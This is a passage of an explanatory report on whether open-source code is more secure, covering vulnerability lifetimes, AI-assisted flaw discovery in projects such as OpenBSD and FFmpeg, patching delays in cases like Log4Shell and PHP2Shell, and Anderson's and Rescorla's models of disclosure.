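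Ozment and Schechter answered him in *Milk or Wine* (2006) with a study of OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers are known for auditing their own code. Its security seemed to improve with age, though slowly. They traced by hand 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years and found that 87 were already present in the study's starting version, from May 1998. Half of these old vulnerabilities took at least 2.6 years to be reported. But reports of them fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and a statistical model suggested that people had found about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in the 1998 version by the end.

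A fall in reports can also mean that people have stopped looking. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they had no record of how many people searched, for how long, or how skilled they were. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people contributing security fixes to Mozilla and the web server Tomcat rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. This may be because more flaws bring in more people to fix them, or because more people find more flaws.

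Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities. They agree that both programs became more secure with age, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code. Their median lifetimes are 477 days for OpenBSD and 308 for Firefox. Alexopoulos and colleagues report 1,082 days for Firefox, more than three times as long. Much of the difference probably comes from how each team dates a flaw. When a fix touches lines of different ages, Shi and colleagues date the flaw from the newest line, and they treat everything older than Firefox 4 as if it began with that release in March 2011.

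Shi and colleagues suggest that Firefox's larger developer community may be one reason its flaws have shorter lifetimes than OpenBSD's, which would fit the many-eyes argument. But they also found nearly ten times as many vulnerabilities per line of code in Firefox as in OpenBSD, so shorter lifetimes do not by themselves make a program safer.

Newer datasets from the Linux kernel are larger but no easier to compare. In February 2024 the kernel project began assigning its own CVE numbers. A few senior engineers now review every change that goes into a stable release and assign a number to anything that fixes "a weakness or an unexpected result". The kernel's CVE count rose about tenfold, mostly because the definition had changed. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,464 of these CVEs. The changes that introduced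 flaws were typically broader and more complex than those that fixed them, which may help explain why reviewers let them through. Standard severity scores had almost no relation to how long a flaw lasted before its fix. The researchers treat the dates when flaws were introduced as approximate, because developers reorganise code and part of the kernel's early history is missing. They also measure the time to a fix separately in each supported version, so delays in copying a fix to older versions count towards a flaw's lifetime.

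### A direct test of Linus's law

Data on how long flaws last don't show whether files that more people work on are safer. Meneely and Williams (2008), in *Evaluating a Suite of Developer Activity Metrics as Measures of Security Vulnerabilities*, studied this in the Linux kernel of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, a version sold to businesses. They used 15 months of development records to identify which of 557 developers had changed each of 10,454 files. They then checked which files were found to have a vulnerability between the release in February 2005 and July 2008, and counted 205, about 2 per cent.

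Meneely and Williams (2009) studied the same kernel and compared Linus's law with the proverb about too many cooks. Files were more likely to be vulnerable if many busy developers had changed them, or if separate groups of developers had changed them without otherwise working together. According to a summary in Alexopoulos and colleagues' survey of reporters, files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a vulnerability as the rest.

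This looks like a refutation, but it has several other possible explanations:

- Long files that change often attract more developers and also give them more chances to make mistakes. Every vulnerable file had changed during the 15 months, compared with 73 per cent of all files. Pebblebed, an investment firm that analysed kernel bugs on its blog, likewise found that Intel's share of the bugs, about 11 per cent, was not far from its 8.4 per cent share of the changes.
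- People who hunt for vulnerabilities may concentrate on the same important files as the developers. A quiet file that nobody has inspected counts as safe.
- The people in this study were changing the code. Raymond's law also depends on testers and readers, who may never change a line.

The pattern also appears in closed-source code. Meneely and Williams cite a study of Windows Vista in which files that many developers had worked on failed more often. The kernel data show that a file isn't safe just because dozens of people have worked on it. Having more people write a file is different from having more people inspect it, and may well make inspection more necessary.

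### Flaws that people missed for decades

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes how Anthropic staff used the AI model to search well-known open-source programs for vulnerabilities. Three of the vulnerabilities they found had been in public code for at least 16 years, and people had missed each for a different reason.

The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. When two computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver can tell the sender which stretches have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported stretch was plausible but did not check the start, which was usually harmless. However, OpenBSD would crash if a single report removed the only gap from the list and also added a new one. This required the start of the stretch to be both before the gap and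 after the last data received. Both could be true only because the position numbers wrap around, like the hours on a clock. An attacker could meet both conditions and crash the machine by choosing a start about two billion positions away. To find the flaw, a reviewer would have had to notice the missing check, the way to cause a crash and the wraparound, and then put them together.

The flaw in FFmpeg, a library that handles video for nearly every major online service, depended on an input that hardly ever occurs. FFmpeg numbers the slices of each video frame and uses 65,535 to mark places that belong to no slice. Real videos have a handful of slices per frame, but if a frame has 65,536, the program mistakes one real slice for an empty place and writes outside its memory. The underlying mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability when the code was reorganised in 2010. People had fuzzed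 FFmpeg for years, but random changes to ordinary videos are very unlikely to produce such a frame. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the flaw critical and thought it would be hard to use in an attack.

The third flaw, in FreeBSD, another open-source operating system, was much simpler and more dangerous. Its file-sharing server copied up to 400 bytes from a network message into a 96-byte space. An attacker anywhere on the internet could use this to take complete control of the machine. It is the same sort of mistake as Pixread's, and it lasted 17 years. Carlini and colleagues suggest that people skip such files because they assume that "obviously someone would have checked that before". If so, having more potential reviewers can reduce the attention that dull files get, since each person leaves them to the others.

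These ages are far longer than typical lifetimes. On the exponential curve, about one vulnerability in 50 would last 16 years and one in 700 would last 27, although the curve is unreliable that far out. A few very old flaws are unsurprising among thousands of finds. The OpenBSD flaw was in the code for nearly all of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, but it could not be among their 140 vulnerabilities because nobody had found it.

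### Numbers and skill

For each search, Anthropic's staff gave the model a program's source code and a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Many copies then ran at once, each on a different file, starting with the highest-rated. A final copy checked whether each report was real and important. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

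Running many copies clearly helped, and giving each one a different file kept them from all searching in the same way. Skill mattered too, and a comparison by Anthropic comes close to isolating its effect. Anthropic ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash in each run on a scale from 1 to 5. The older Claude Opus 4.6 reached at most level 3, and only once, while Mythos Preview reached level 5, full control of the program, in ten cases. Both had the same number of attempts, so the difference came from the model. The scale measures skill at exploiting flaws as well as finding them, so the comparison is somewhat less direct evidence for the discovery premise.

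Anthropic sells the models it was testing, but others noticed the change too. LWN, a publication for Linux developers, wrote in its *Weekly Edition for April 16, 2026* (2026) that open-source maintainers were widely reporting a difference in the quality of AI-generated security reports. These maintainers probably had no financial reason to praise the tools.

The HAWK case separates the effect of skill from that of attention more clearly than any of the software cases. HAWK was a proposed US standard for digital signatures that even quantum computers should be unable to forge. Its designers had published it so that experts could try to break it, and the experts had two years to do so. In July 2026 Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys.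 Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the strength cuts that work by far more than half. The search took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com, and nobody had yet put it into use.

Specialists looked for mistakes in HAWK for two years before anyone found the weakness. The many-eyes argument's premise that people will look was therefore met. Lack of interest cannot explain why the weakness lasted, although it might explain why a flaw survives in a dull FreeBSD file.

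### Whether openness failed or let the new inspector look

A critic can take the old flaws as proof that openness failed. OpenBSD's code was public for all 27 years, and its developers cared more about security than most. Thousands of people could have noticed the missing check, but nobody reported it.

A defender of openness can reply that because open-source code is public, a new and better method of inspection could be applied to it at once. Anthropic's staff did not need OpenBSD's permission to read its code, and they could send the developers an exact explanation of what they found. Cimpanu (2026) reports in *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 23,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 open-source projects by late May 2026. Even Josh Bressers, who writes about open-source security and calls Linus's law nonsense, observed that a great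 many people were now using language models to search for vulnerabilities and finding them everywhere.

The critic has the better case about the past. Raymond's claim that almost every problem would be characterised quickly was wrong for vulnerabilities, even in projects with many users and some very good inspectors. HAWK is the defender's strongest example, because public review worked there before anyone could be harmed. But people had organised that review to take place before deployment, whereas most open-source code goes into use before anyone inspects it.

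It is less certain how much the new inspectors depend on code being published. Carlini and colleagues also used Mythos Preview on closed browsers and operating systems. The model reconstructed plausible source code from the compiled programs and then found vulnerabilities in them. Published source code still saves this step and makes a fix easier to propose, but a model this capable can find flaws without it. At first only about 50 organisations could use the model, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. Its finds are therefore good evidence that skilled inspectors can find many flaws in public code, but much weaker evidence that a large public crowd will supply such inspectors. Finding the flaws also did not make users safe by itself. When Anthropic published its results in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities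 the model had found.

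## How a reported flaw becomes an installed fix

Finding a flaw protects nobody until other people act on it. Someone has to check the report, someone has to write a patch, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. These people seldom all work for the same organisation. The repair premise covers the work up to the patch's release, and the uptake premise covers what happens afterwards.

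### From the report to the user's machine

A new report first goes through triage, in which someone reproduces the flaw, checks whether it is already known and judges how serious it is. A small group of volunteers and paid contractors does this work for the programming language PHP. According to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), the group gives no verdict until one of its members has read the report and tried to reproduce the flaw.

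Finders normally report flaws to maintainers through coordinated disclosure, which usually gives the maintainers 90 days to write a patch, test it and release a new version before the finder publishes the details. If the patch comes out sooner, the finder publishes the details about 45 days after it.

The fix usually reaches some users indirectly. Linux distributors such as Debian and Red Hat copy the fix into the older versions they support. Projects that include the library and companies that build it into their products have to adopt the new version and then make their own releases. Finally, whoever runs the software has to install the update and often restart the program.

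### How fast and how well maintainers fix flaws

Li and Paxson's *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017) is the broadest study of how flaws are repaired. They followed links in the US National Vulnerability Database to the code changes that fixed each flaw, and collected 4,080 fixes for 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. They then compared the date of each fix with the earliest date on which an advisory, mailing list or database had made the flaw public.

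Developers had written a fix by the day of disclosure for 78.8 per cent of the vulnerabilities, and between 5 and 6 per cent were still open 30 days later. They seem to have put serious flaws first, since they had fixed 88 per cent of the high-severity ones by disclosure but only 59 per cent of the low-severity ones. Most of the fixes were small. The median security fix changed 7 lines of code, compared with 16 for other bug fixes, and 70 per cent changed only one file.

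These figures make open source look somewhat better than it is, because the study included only vulnerabilities that somebody had fixed. If Pixread's maintainer had abandoned the project, its flaw would have been missing from the data rather than counted as a slow repair. The study therefore shows how quickly developers fix flaws when they do fix them, but not how often flaws go unfixed.

Some fixes also fail. Li and Paxson looked for vulnerabilities that had needed more than one code change and set aside those where all the changes came within 24 hours. That left 440, or 14.2 per cent of the total. They examined 50 of these by hand and found that the first fix had been incomplete in 26 cases and had introduced a new error in 17, with four cases in both groups. Scaling up gives:

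- incomplete fixes: 14.2% × 26/50 ≈ 7%
- harmful fixes: 14.2% × 17/50 ≈ 5%

These estimates are rough because they come from a sample of 50. Li and Paxson think the true figures are higher, because they could find a second fix only if its description mentioned the first fix or the CVE number. Developers typically took half a year to complete an incomplete fix, and users who had installed the incomplete version may have thought they were safe during that time.

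The study also found a risk specific to open development. When developers save a fix in a public repository, anyone can read it, but users usually have to wait for the next release to get it. More than half of the vulnerabilities had a fix in the repository over a week before disclosure (over two weeks, according to Li and Paxson's shorter 2018 version). An attacker watching the repository can use that time to work out the flaw from the fix and attack systems that are still unpatched.

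### Project Glasswing's figures

All of Li and Paxson's data come from before 2017, when people found flaws slowly enough for most projects to keep up. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which it and about 50 partners used its Mythos Preview model to look for vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives the results of that scan stage by stage.

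| Stage | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | All severities, before any human check |
| Estimated high or critical | 6,202 | The model's own estimate of severity |
| Assessed | 1,752 | The high or critical candidates that people had checked so far |
| Valid | 1,587 | Real flaws, whatever their severity turned out to be |
| Confirmed high or critical | 1,094 | Severity as judged by the assessors |
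| High or critical, reported to maintainers | About 530 | Includes some that nobody had checked |
| Patched | 75 | Out of the 530 |

The count falls for different reasons at different stages, so dividing the last number by the first gives a misleading fix rate of 0.3 per cent. It fell from 23,019 to 6,202 because of a decision to concentrate on serious flaws, and from 6,202 to 1,752 because nobody had yet looked at the other 4,450. Only the step from 1,752 to 1,587 measures the model's accuracy, and it shows that 90.6 per cent of the assessed candidates were real. The model's severity estimates were less reliable, since assessors rated only 62.4 per cent as high or critical.

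Some of the 530 reported flaws fall outside the 1,587 valid ones, because some maintainers had asked for reports without waiting for a human check. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of these unchecked reports, 175 of which the model rated high or critical. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. The useful ratio for the repair premise is 75 patches to 530 reports, or 14 per cent, from a programme that was only weeks old.

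Anthropic gives three reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the reports were still early in their 90-day window. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic probably didn't count some patches. Its reports also added work for maintainers who already had too much to do.

#### The count in November

We can use the later figures to check the first reason. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the totals for 22 May, which cover flaws of every severity. Anthropic (2026) published the corresponding totals for 2 November.

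| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled, because reports grew by about 21 a day and patches by about 3. The 90-day windows for the flaws reported by 22 May had all run out by late August. Even if all 629 patches were for those first 1,596 reports, about three-fifths of the reports would still have had no known patch in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings were duplicates, which the company stopped counting. The first 1,596 may therefore have contained fewer separate flaws, and the true share patched may be somewhat higher. Still, counting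 too early no longer explains most of the gap between reports and patches.

The security company VulnCheck is more critical in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, 15 of them since early September, and calls the result a staggering failure. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited just two of the 442 CVEs it could trace to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may be of little use to attackers, or private reporting may have kept attackers from learning about them in time.

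KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis from a German site about AI, compares VulnCheck's reading with Anthropic's figures and accepts only part of the criticism. Anthropic's ledger has one large omission because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco use the model on their own products and patch what they find without reporting it there. Outsiders cannot count those fixes.

Known fixes by organisations with paid staff came much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of another Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 flaws within three weeks of its launch. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that companies fix their own code, while an open-source fix usually needs a volunteer and coordinated disclosure. Firefox is also open source, so publishing the code does not in itself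 make repair slow. These are all Anthropic's figures for its own products, but the contrast is too large to be explained only by how the fixes were counted.

### More reports than maintainers can handle

Maintainers had complained about AI-written reports well before Glasswing. Anyone could ask a chatbot to find a vulnerability and send in its answer, which was often a confident description of a flaw that did not exist. Writing such a report takes a minute, but a maintainer may need an hour or more to dismiss it safely.

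The quality of reports has improved a great deal since then. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a change from "mostly slop" to high-quality reports, which matches what maintainers told LWN in April. But better reports can mean more work, because each genuine flaw needs a fix. Suppose Pixread's maintainer has five hours a week for security, a report takes one hour to check, and a fix takes ten. If one report in twenty is genuine, twenty reports take 30 hours, or six weeks. If all twenty are genuine, they take 220 hours, or 44 weeks, and during that time the maintainer has a list of known flaws that are still unfixed.

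Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down to give them time to design patches. High- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws already patched, so it will probably rise as maintainers get to the harder ones.

Anthropic was also short of people. By October it had reviewed about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidates. It then launched a service that sends unreviewed findings straight to projects that sign up. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and concedes that many cannot.

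VulnCheck objects that this moves the checking from Anthropic to the maintainers. Its example is curl, a data-transfer tool that a huge number of programs use. Of 34 published reports from the service, curl's maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. The accuracy on Anthropic's November dashboard is much higher, at 94.2 per cent, but that figure applies to findings that outside security firms have reviewed, and it counts any real bug, including duplicates and flaws that a maintainer does not intend to fix. Curl's maintainers applied the stricter test that matters for repair, which is whether a report describes a security problem in their program.

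### Log4Shell and copies nobody knew about

Log4Shell, a vulnerability in the Java library Log4j, shows how a fix can be written quickly and still go uninstalled. Programs use Log4j to record events such as failed logins. Affected versions treated certain text in a log entry as an instruction to fetch something from another computer. An attacker could type that text into a login form or chat window, and if the program logged it, the server might download and run the attacker's code.

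An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw privately on 24 November 2021. It became public on 9 December, and Log4j's maintainers, who were mostly volunteers, announced a fixed version the next day. The fix turned out to be incomplete, and they released several more versions before the end of the month. Even so, a few people fixed one of the most serious flaws in the internet's history within weeks, so the repair premise held up well.

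Many organisations could not install the new version because they didn't know they were running the old one. Google engineers who traced the connections between Java packages found that more than 80 per cent of the affected packages did not use Log4j directly. They used it through other packages, often in a chain of five links. If each project in such a chain waits for the one before it and then takes three weeks to test and release its own update, the fix takes fifteen weeks to reach the last one. A single abandoned project can stop the fix from reaching the projects after it. Companies also sold finished products with Log4j inside, and their customers could not easily see or replace it.

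In July 2022 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, predicted that vulnerable copies of Log4j would remain in use for a decade or longer. Sonatype, which runs the main public repository for Java packages, recorded about 40 million downloads of vulnerable Log4j versions in 2025, or 13 per cent of all Log4j downloads that year. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so this is not a count of exposed machines. But the downloads show that, four years after the fix, people were still building software with the flaw when a safe version was available free from the same repository.

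### PHP2Shell and the race to install

Attackers can also learn from a patch by comparing the old version with the new one, seeing which lines changed and working out what was wrong. They then race to exploit the flaw before users install the patch. In October 2026 this race involved a large part of the web.

PHP runs about 70 per cent of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in it in 2024, which stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that in early August 2026 the security firm Calif, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, built an attack that could take control of PHP servers. The attack, which became known as PHP2Shell, involved two critical flaws, both more than ten years old. In one of them, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at exactly the wrong moment could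 leave half-prepared data behind, which PHP would later treat as valid (PHP Foundation, 2026, *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*).

According to Pearlman, this repair changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines, whereas Li and Paxson found a seven-line fix to be typical. A small group worked on it in secret for about ten weeks. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation blamed the delay on making decisions by consensus and having too few specialists.

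News of the flaws leaked shortly before the planned release. On Tuesday 20 October, the CVE numbers appeared on forums, with a rumour that the flaws had the maximum severity score of 10 (they scored 9.2). Calif then accidentally published a video of its working attack. On Wednesday morning Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-built copies of open-source software, released copies containing the fix. The PHP project then released its patched versions that day, earlier than planned.

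Users then had to find and install the fixes. A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages, as EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) reports. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right package and how to tell whether it had installed. The project had patched only PHP 8.2 to 8.5, so anyone on an older series had to upgrade or find a fix from someone else.

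Attackers also moved quickly. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that mass activity began shortly after the release and that many servers were running outdated versions. The timing fits the idea that attackers learned from the patch what to look for, although the leaks and the video came at almost the same time and must have helped. Amazon had recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the patch and three days before the CVE numbers leaked, so someone outside the group may already have known about the flaws. If so, waiting longer would have helped attackers too.

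Defenders seem to have fared well at first. The security commentator Adrian Sanabria wrote in the second week that he had seen attacks succeed against decoy servers but knew of no real breaches. He put this down partly to luck, because the flaws were very hard to exploit and none of the public attack programs seemed to work. He also pointed out that old routers, network storage boxes and office appliances contain PHP, and their owners may never update them. He considered these devices a low risk as long as they are not exposed to untrusted networks, but forgotten copies of this kind have kept the Log4Shell flaw exploitable.

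Even websites that had installed the October patch had to update again after the project fixed seven more critical vulnerabilities in November. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that one of them existed because the first PHP2Shell fix was incomplete. The project corrected that fix in about four weeks, compared with the half-year typical in Li and Paxson's sample.

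### What software repair depends on

Someone has to be able to write the fix. Most flaws take only a few lines from a person who knows the code, but that person may have no time or may have left. PHP2Shell needed rarer skills and much more work. AI models can now propose patches as well as find flaws, which should help, and Anthropic's business customers already use them this way. A maintainer still has to check that a proposed patch fixes the flaw without breaking something else, and in Li and Paxson's data, people with years of experience got this wrong fairly often.

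Repair also requires people to trust how flaws are reported and how fixes are delivered. Finders must be able to report a flaw without alerting attackers, which failed at the last moment for PHP. Users must be able to trust that an update is genuine and safe. The xz backdoor was distributed in official releases, so the people who updated fastest were the ones who received it. Ordinary faulty updates also reduce trust, because an owner whose website broke after one update has a reason to wait a week before installing the next. Automatic installation would get many more fixes in place before attackers could exploit the flaws, but it would also spread a bad update to everyone at once.

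Finally, users have to want the fix. Software users nearly always do, even when they are slow to install it, because an unpatched server puts its owner at risk. The kiosk manufacturer had forgotten about Pixread, and the companies still downloading old versions of Log4j are probably careless or afraid of breaking something. Better tools, clearer warnings and more money can therefore get more software users to install fixes, but they may not help when someone using a released model prefers the unfixed version.

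## Whether open-source software is more secure than closed software

Heartbleed, Log4Shell and PHP2Shell were all flaws in open-source programs, but closed programs have had very serious flaws too, so examples like these can't show whether publishing source code improves security. Publishing it helps both the people who fix flaws and the people who exploit them. For software, the balance premise holds if it helps the people fixing flaws more.

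### Anderson's symmetry argument

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that in an ideal world, openness helps attackers and defenders equally. He restated the argument in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* (2005). He started from reliability growth models, which engineers use to estimate how much more dependable a program becomes as people test it.

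Suppose a program contains many independent flaws, some much harder to trigger than others. Each hour of testing has a small chance Eᵢ of triggering flaw number i, so the chance that this flaw is still undetected after t hours is e^(−Eᵢt). The rate at which testers find new flaws is the sum over all of them:

E₁e^(−E₁t) + E₂e^(−E₂t) + E₃e^(−E₃t) + …

Most of the sum comes from flaws that take around t hours to find, because testers have probably removed the easy flaws already and hardly any test triggers the very hard ones. Anderson and two colleagues had shown earlier that, over a wide range of t, the sum is close to K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. The result is easiest to see if the flaws are spread evenly over levels of difficulty, so that there are K flaws in each band where the hardest flaw takes e (about 2.7) times as long to find as the easiest. The density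 of flaws at rate E is then K/E, and the integral of E × (K/E) × e^(−Et) over all rates is K/t.

On this model, reliability improves slowly. Testers have to double the total amount of testing to halve the rate at which flaws turn up. After ten years of steady testing, an eleventh year lowers the rate by only 9 per cent.

Now suppose the developer publishes the source code, which makes flaws λ times easier to find. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. In t hours of testing, defenders find as many flaws as they would in λt hours without the source code, so a person searching without it would then find new flaws at a rate of only K/(λt). But attackers also have the source code and search λ times faster, so their rate is λ × K/(λt) = K/t, the same as when the source code was closed.

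For example, let K be 10, t be 1,000 hours and λ be 5. An attacker on the closed program finds 10/1,000 = 0.01 flaws an hour, or one every 100 hours. If the program is open, the defenders' testing counts as 5,000 hours, which would cut the rate to 0.002. The attacker's fivefold gain brings it back to 0.01. The result changes only if the two sides gain different amounts:

| Program | Defenders' gain | Attackers' gain | Flaws an attacker finds per hour | Hours per flaw |
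|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Open, equal gains | 5 | 5 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Open, defenders gain less | 2 | 5 | 0.025 | 40 |
| Open, defenders gain more | 10 | 5 | 0.005 | 200 |

One objection is that a company's own staff can still read its secret code. If staff with the source code had done all 1,000 hours of testing, and attackers had to work without it, an attacker would need 500 hours to find a flaw. Anderson answers that outsiders soon do far more testing than the staff. Thirty employees who test for six months put in perhaps 30,000 hours, which are equivalent to 150,000 hours without the source code if λ is 5. Twenty thousand customers who each try the program for 100 hours put in 2 million hours.

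This answer works better for ordinary bugs than for vulnerabilities, which normal use seldom triggers. Anderson himself writes that security testing is much more effective when testers are hostile. The staff's advantage could therefore last a long time. In that case, publishing the code would help attackers more than defenders, unless it brought in skilled inspectors whom the company would not have hired.

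AI may make the difference between open and closed software matter less. Carlini and colleagues' model could reconstruct plausible source code from compiled programs, and λ is closer to 1 for anyone with such a model.

### What breaks the symmetry

Anderson's proof that open and closed programs are equally secure assumes that flaws are numerous and independent, that people find them at random, and that somebody fixes each one immediately. He did not conclude that the two are equally secure in practice. The last assumption is unrealistic, since Log4j's users were slow to repair their systems and thousands of the flaws reported through Glasswing have not been patched. Anderson compares his result with a theorem that all well-behaved auction designs raise the same amount of money under ideal conditions. Yet small differences in the rules had huge effects when European governments auctioned mobile-phone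 frequencies. Such theorems are useful because they direct attention to the conditions that matter.

He discusses more than a dozen such conditions. The table lists the main ones and the type of program each tends to favour, though several could favour either type.

| Condition | Why it matters | Tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of attack | Attackers can check published code for the weakness at once, but need longer to test a closed program | Closed, for a while |
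| Cost of reports | Testers with source code find more flaws, so the developer must fix more to reach the same reliability | Closed |
| Neglected components | Attackers can concentrate on dull code that volunteers ignore | Closed |
| New features | New code brings new flaws, and commercial developers tend to add more of it | Open |
| Initial quality | Programmers may take more care if others will read their code | Open |
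| Developers' incentives | Some companies keep quiet about flaws until publicity forces them to act | Open |
| Quality of testing | Some users report problems better, and some programs attract more hostile testers | Either |
| Related flaws | One discovery leads people to many similar flaws | Either |
| Free riding | Everyone benefits from a fix, so each user contributes too little | Neither |

Related flaws can be especially dangerous for a system that few people have examined. For about 20 years, banks had protected cash-machine PINs with specialised processors that hardly anyone outside the payment industry had studied. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Secrecy delayed the attacks, but it also kept the designers from learning about the weaknesses while they could still fix them one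 at a time.

Anderson thinks the attacker's advantage over the defender matters more than neglected components. If a program has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average, an attacker needs only about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, but there is only a 0.1 per cent chance that they include the one the attacker found. The attacker has this advantage whether the program is open or closed.

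### Rescorla's argument against looking for flaws

People debating openness usually assume that finding and fixing flaws makes users safer. Rescorla questioned this in 2004, with data on four operating systems that showed little sign that flaws were running out. Attackers learn about a flaw from its patch, and many users install the patch late. So if nobody else would ever have found the flaw, disclosing it causes some attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

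Let C_pub be the damage from attacks after disclosure, C_priv the damage while only attackers know about the flaw, and p the chance that an attacker will find it independently. A researcher who discloses the flaw causes damage of C_pub. If she keeps quiet, the expected damage is p × (C_priv + C_pub). Disclosure therefore reduces the damage only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub, which is the same as C_priv/C_pub > (1 − p)/p.

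The secret attacks have to be nine times as damaging as the public ones if p is 10 per cent, and twice as damaging if p is one in three. Rescorla thought the secret attacks were probably less damaging than the public ones, because fewer attackers know about a secret flaw and a widely used attack soon attracts notice.

He also considered the case where attackers eventually find every flaw, in which most people would still prefer the damage to come later. His most optimistic estimate was that half of all flaws turn up within about two and a half years. Using that estimate, and assuming that people discount future losses by 3 per cent a year, he calculated that discovery by attackers would have to be 12 per cent more damaging than disclosure by researchers to justify disclosing now. With a discount rate of 12 per cent a year, it would have to be 52 per cent more damaging.

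The calculation can differ between open and closed software. A company with closed code may be able to avoid some of the public attacks by including a fix in a routine update without saying what it repairs. Rescorla considered this generally impossible for open-source projects, since anyone can read the change. He was less sure how long it would work for closed software, and mentioned persistent rumours that attackers already studied compiled patches to learn what they fixed.

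#### How often people find the same flaw

Whether Rescorla is right depends heavily on p. In a 2004 email exchange, a critic told him that experience suggested different people often find the same bugs, and Rescorla replied that this was an open question.

Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), used Microsoft's security bulletins to estimate how often people independently find the same vulnerability. At least two people had independently found 14 (7.7 per cent) of the 182 vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2004 that Microsoft credited to named reporters. The true rate was probably higher, because the bulletins include a second finder only if that person reports the vulnerability before the patch is released, and Microsoft usually released a patch in less than three months. In one slower case, the second report came about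 fifteen months after the first, and Microsoft still had no patch.

Later estimates were somewhat higher. The Belfer Center's *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), by Herr, Schneier and Morris, puts the rediscovery rate at 12.7 per cent overall, with 10.8 per cent for Chrome and 21.9 per cent for Android. The research organisation RAND, however, reported a low rate for flaws that people had kept secret to exploit them. According to the security company Flashpoint, RAND suggested that these people may look for different kinds of flaws than people who report what they find. Flashpoint doubts that RAND had the dates it needed to measure the overlap properly.

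RAND's explanation points to a weakness in the other figures. Microsoft's bulletins show how often two well-meaning researchers find the same flaw, but p in Rescorla's formula is the chance that an attacker finds it. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium and Firefox, makes the related point that a report is most valuable if attackers would otherwise have exploited the flaw before another well-meaning person reported it.

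AI tools seem to have raised the rate sharply. Willy Tarreau, a developer who helps handle Linux kernel security reports, wrote in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that reports had grown from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. He said most were now correct, and that two people reported the same bug every day, which had never happened before. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior kernel maintainer, saw duplicates arrive within the few days it took to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing program Samba, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that perhaps a third of the program's valid security bugs were reported more than once.

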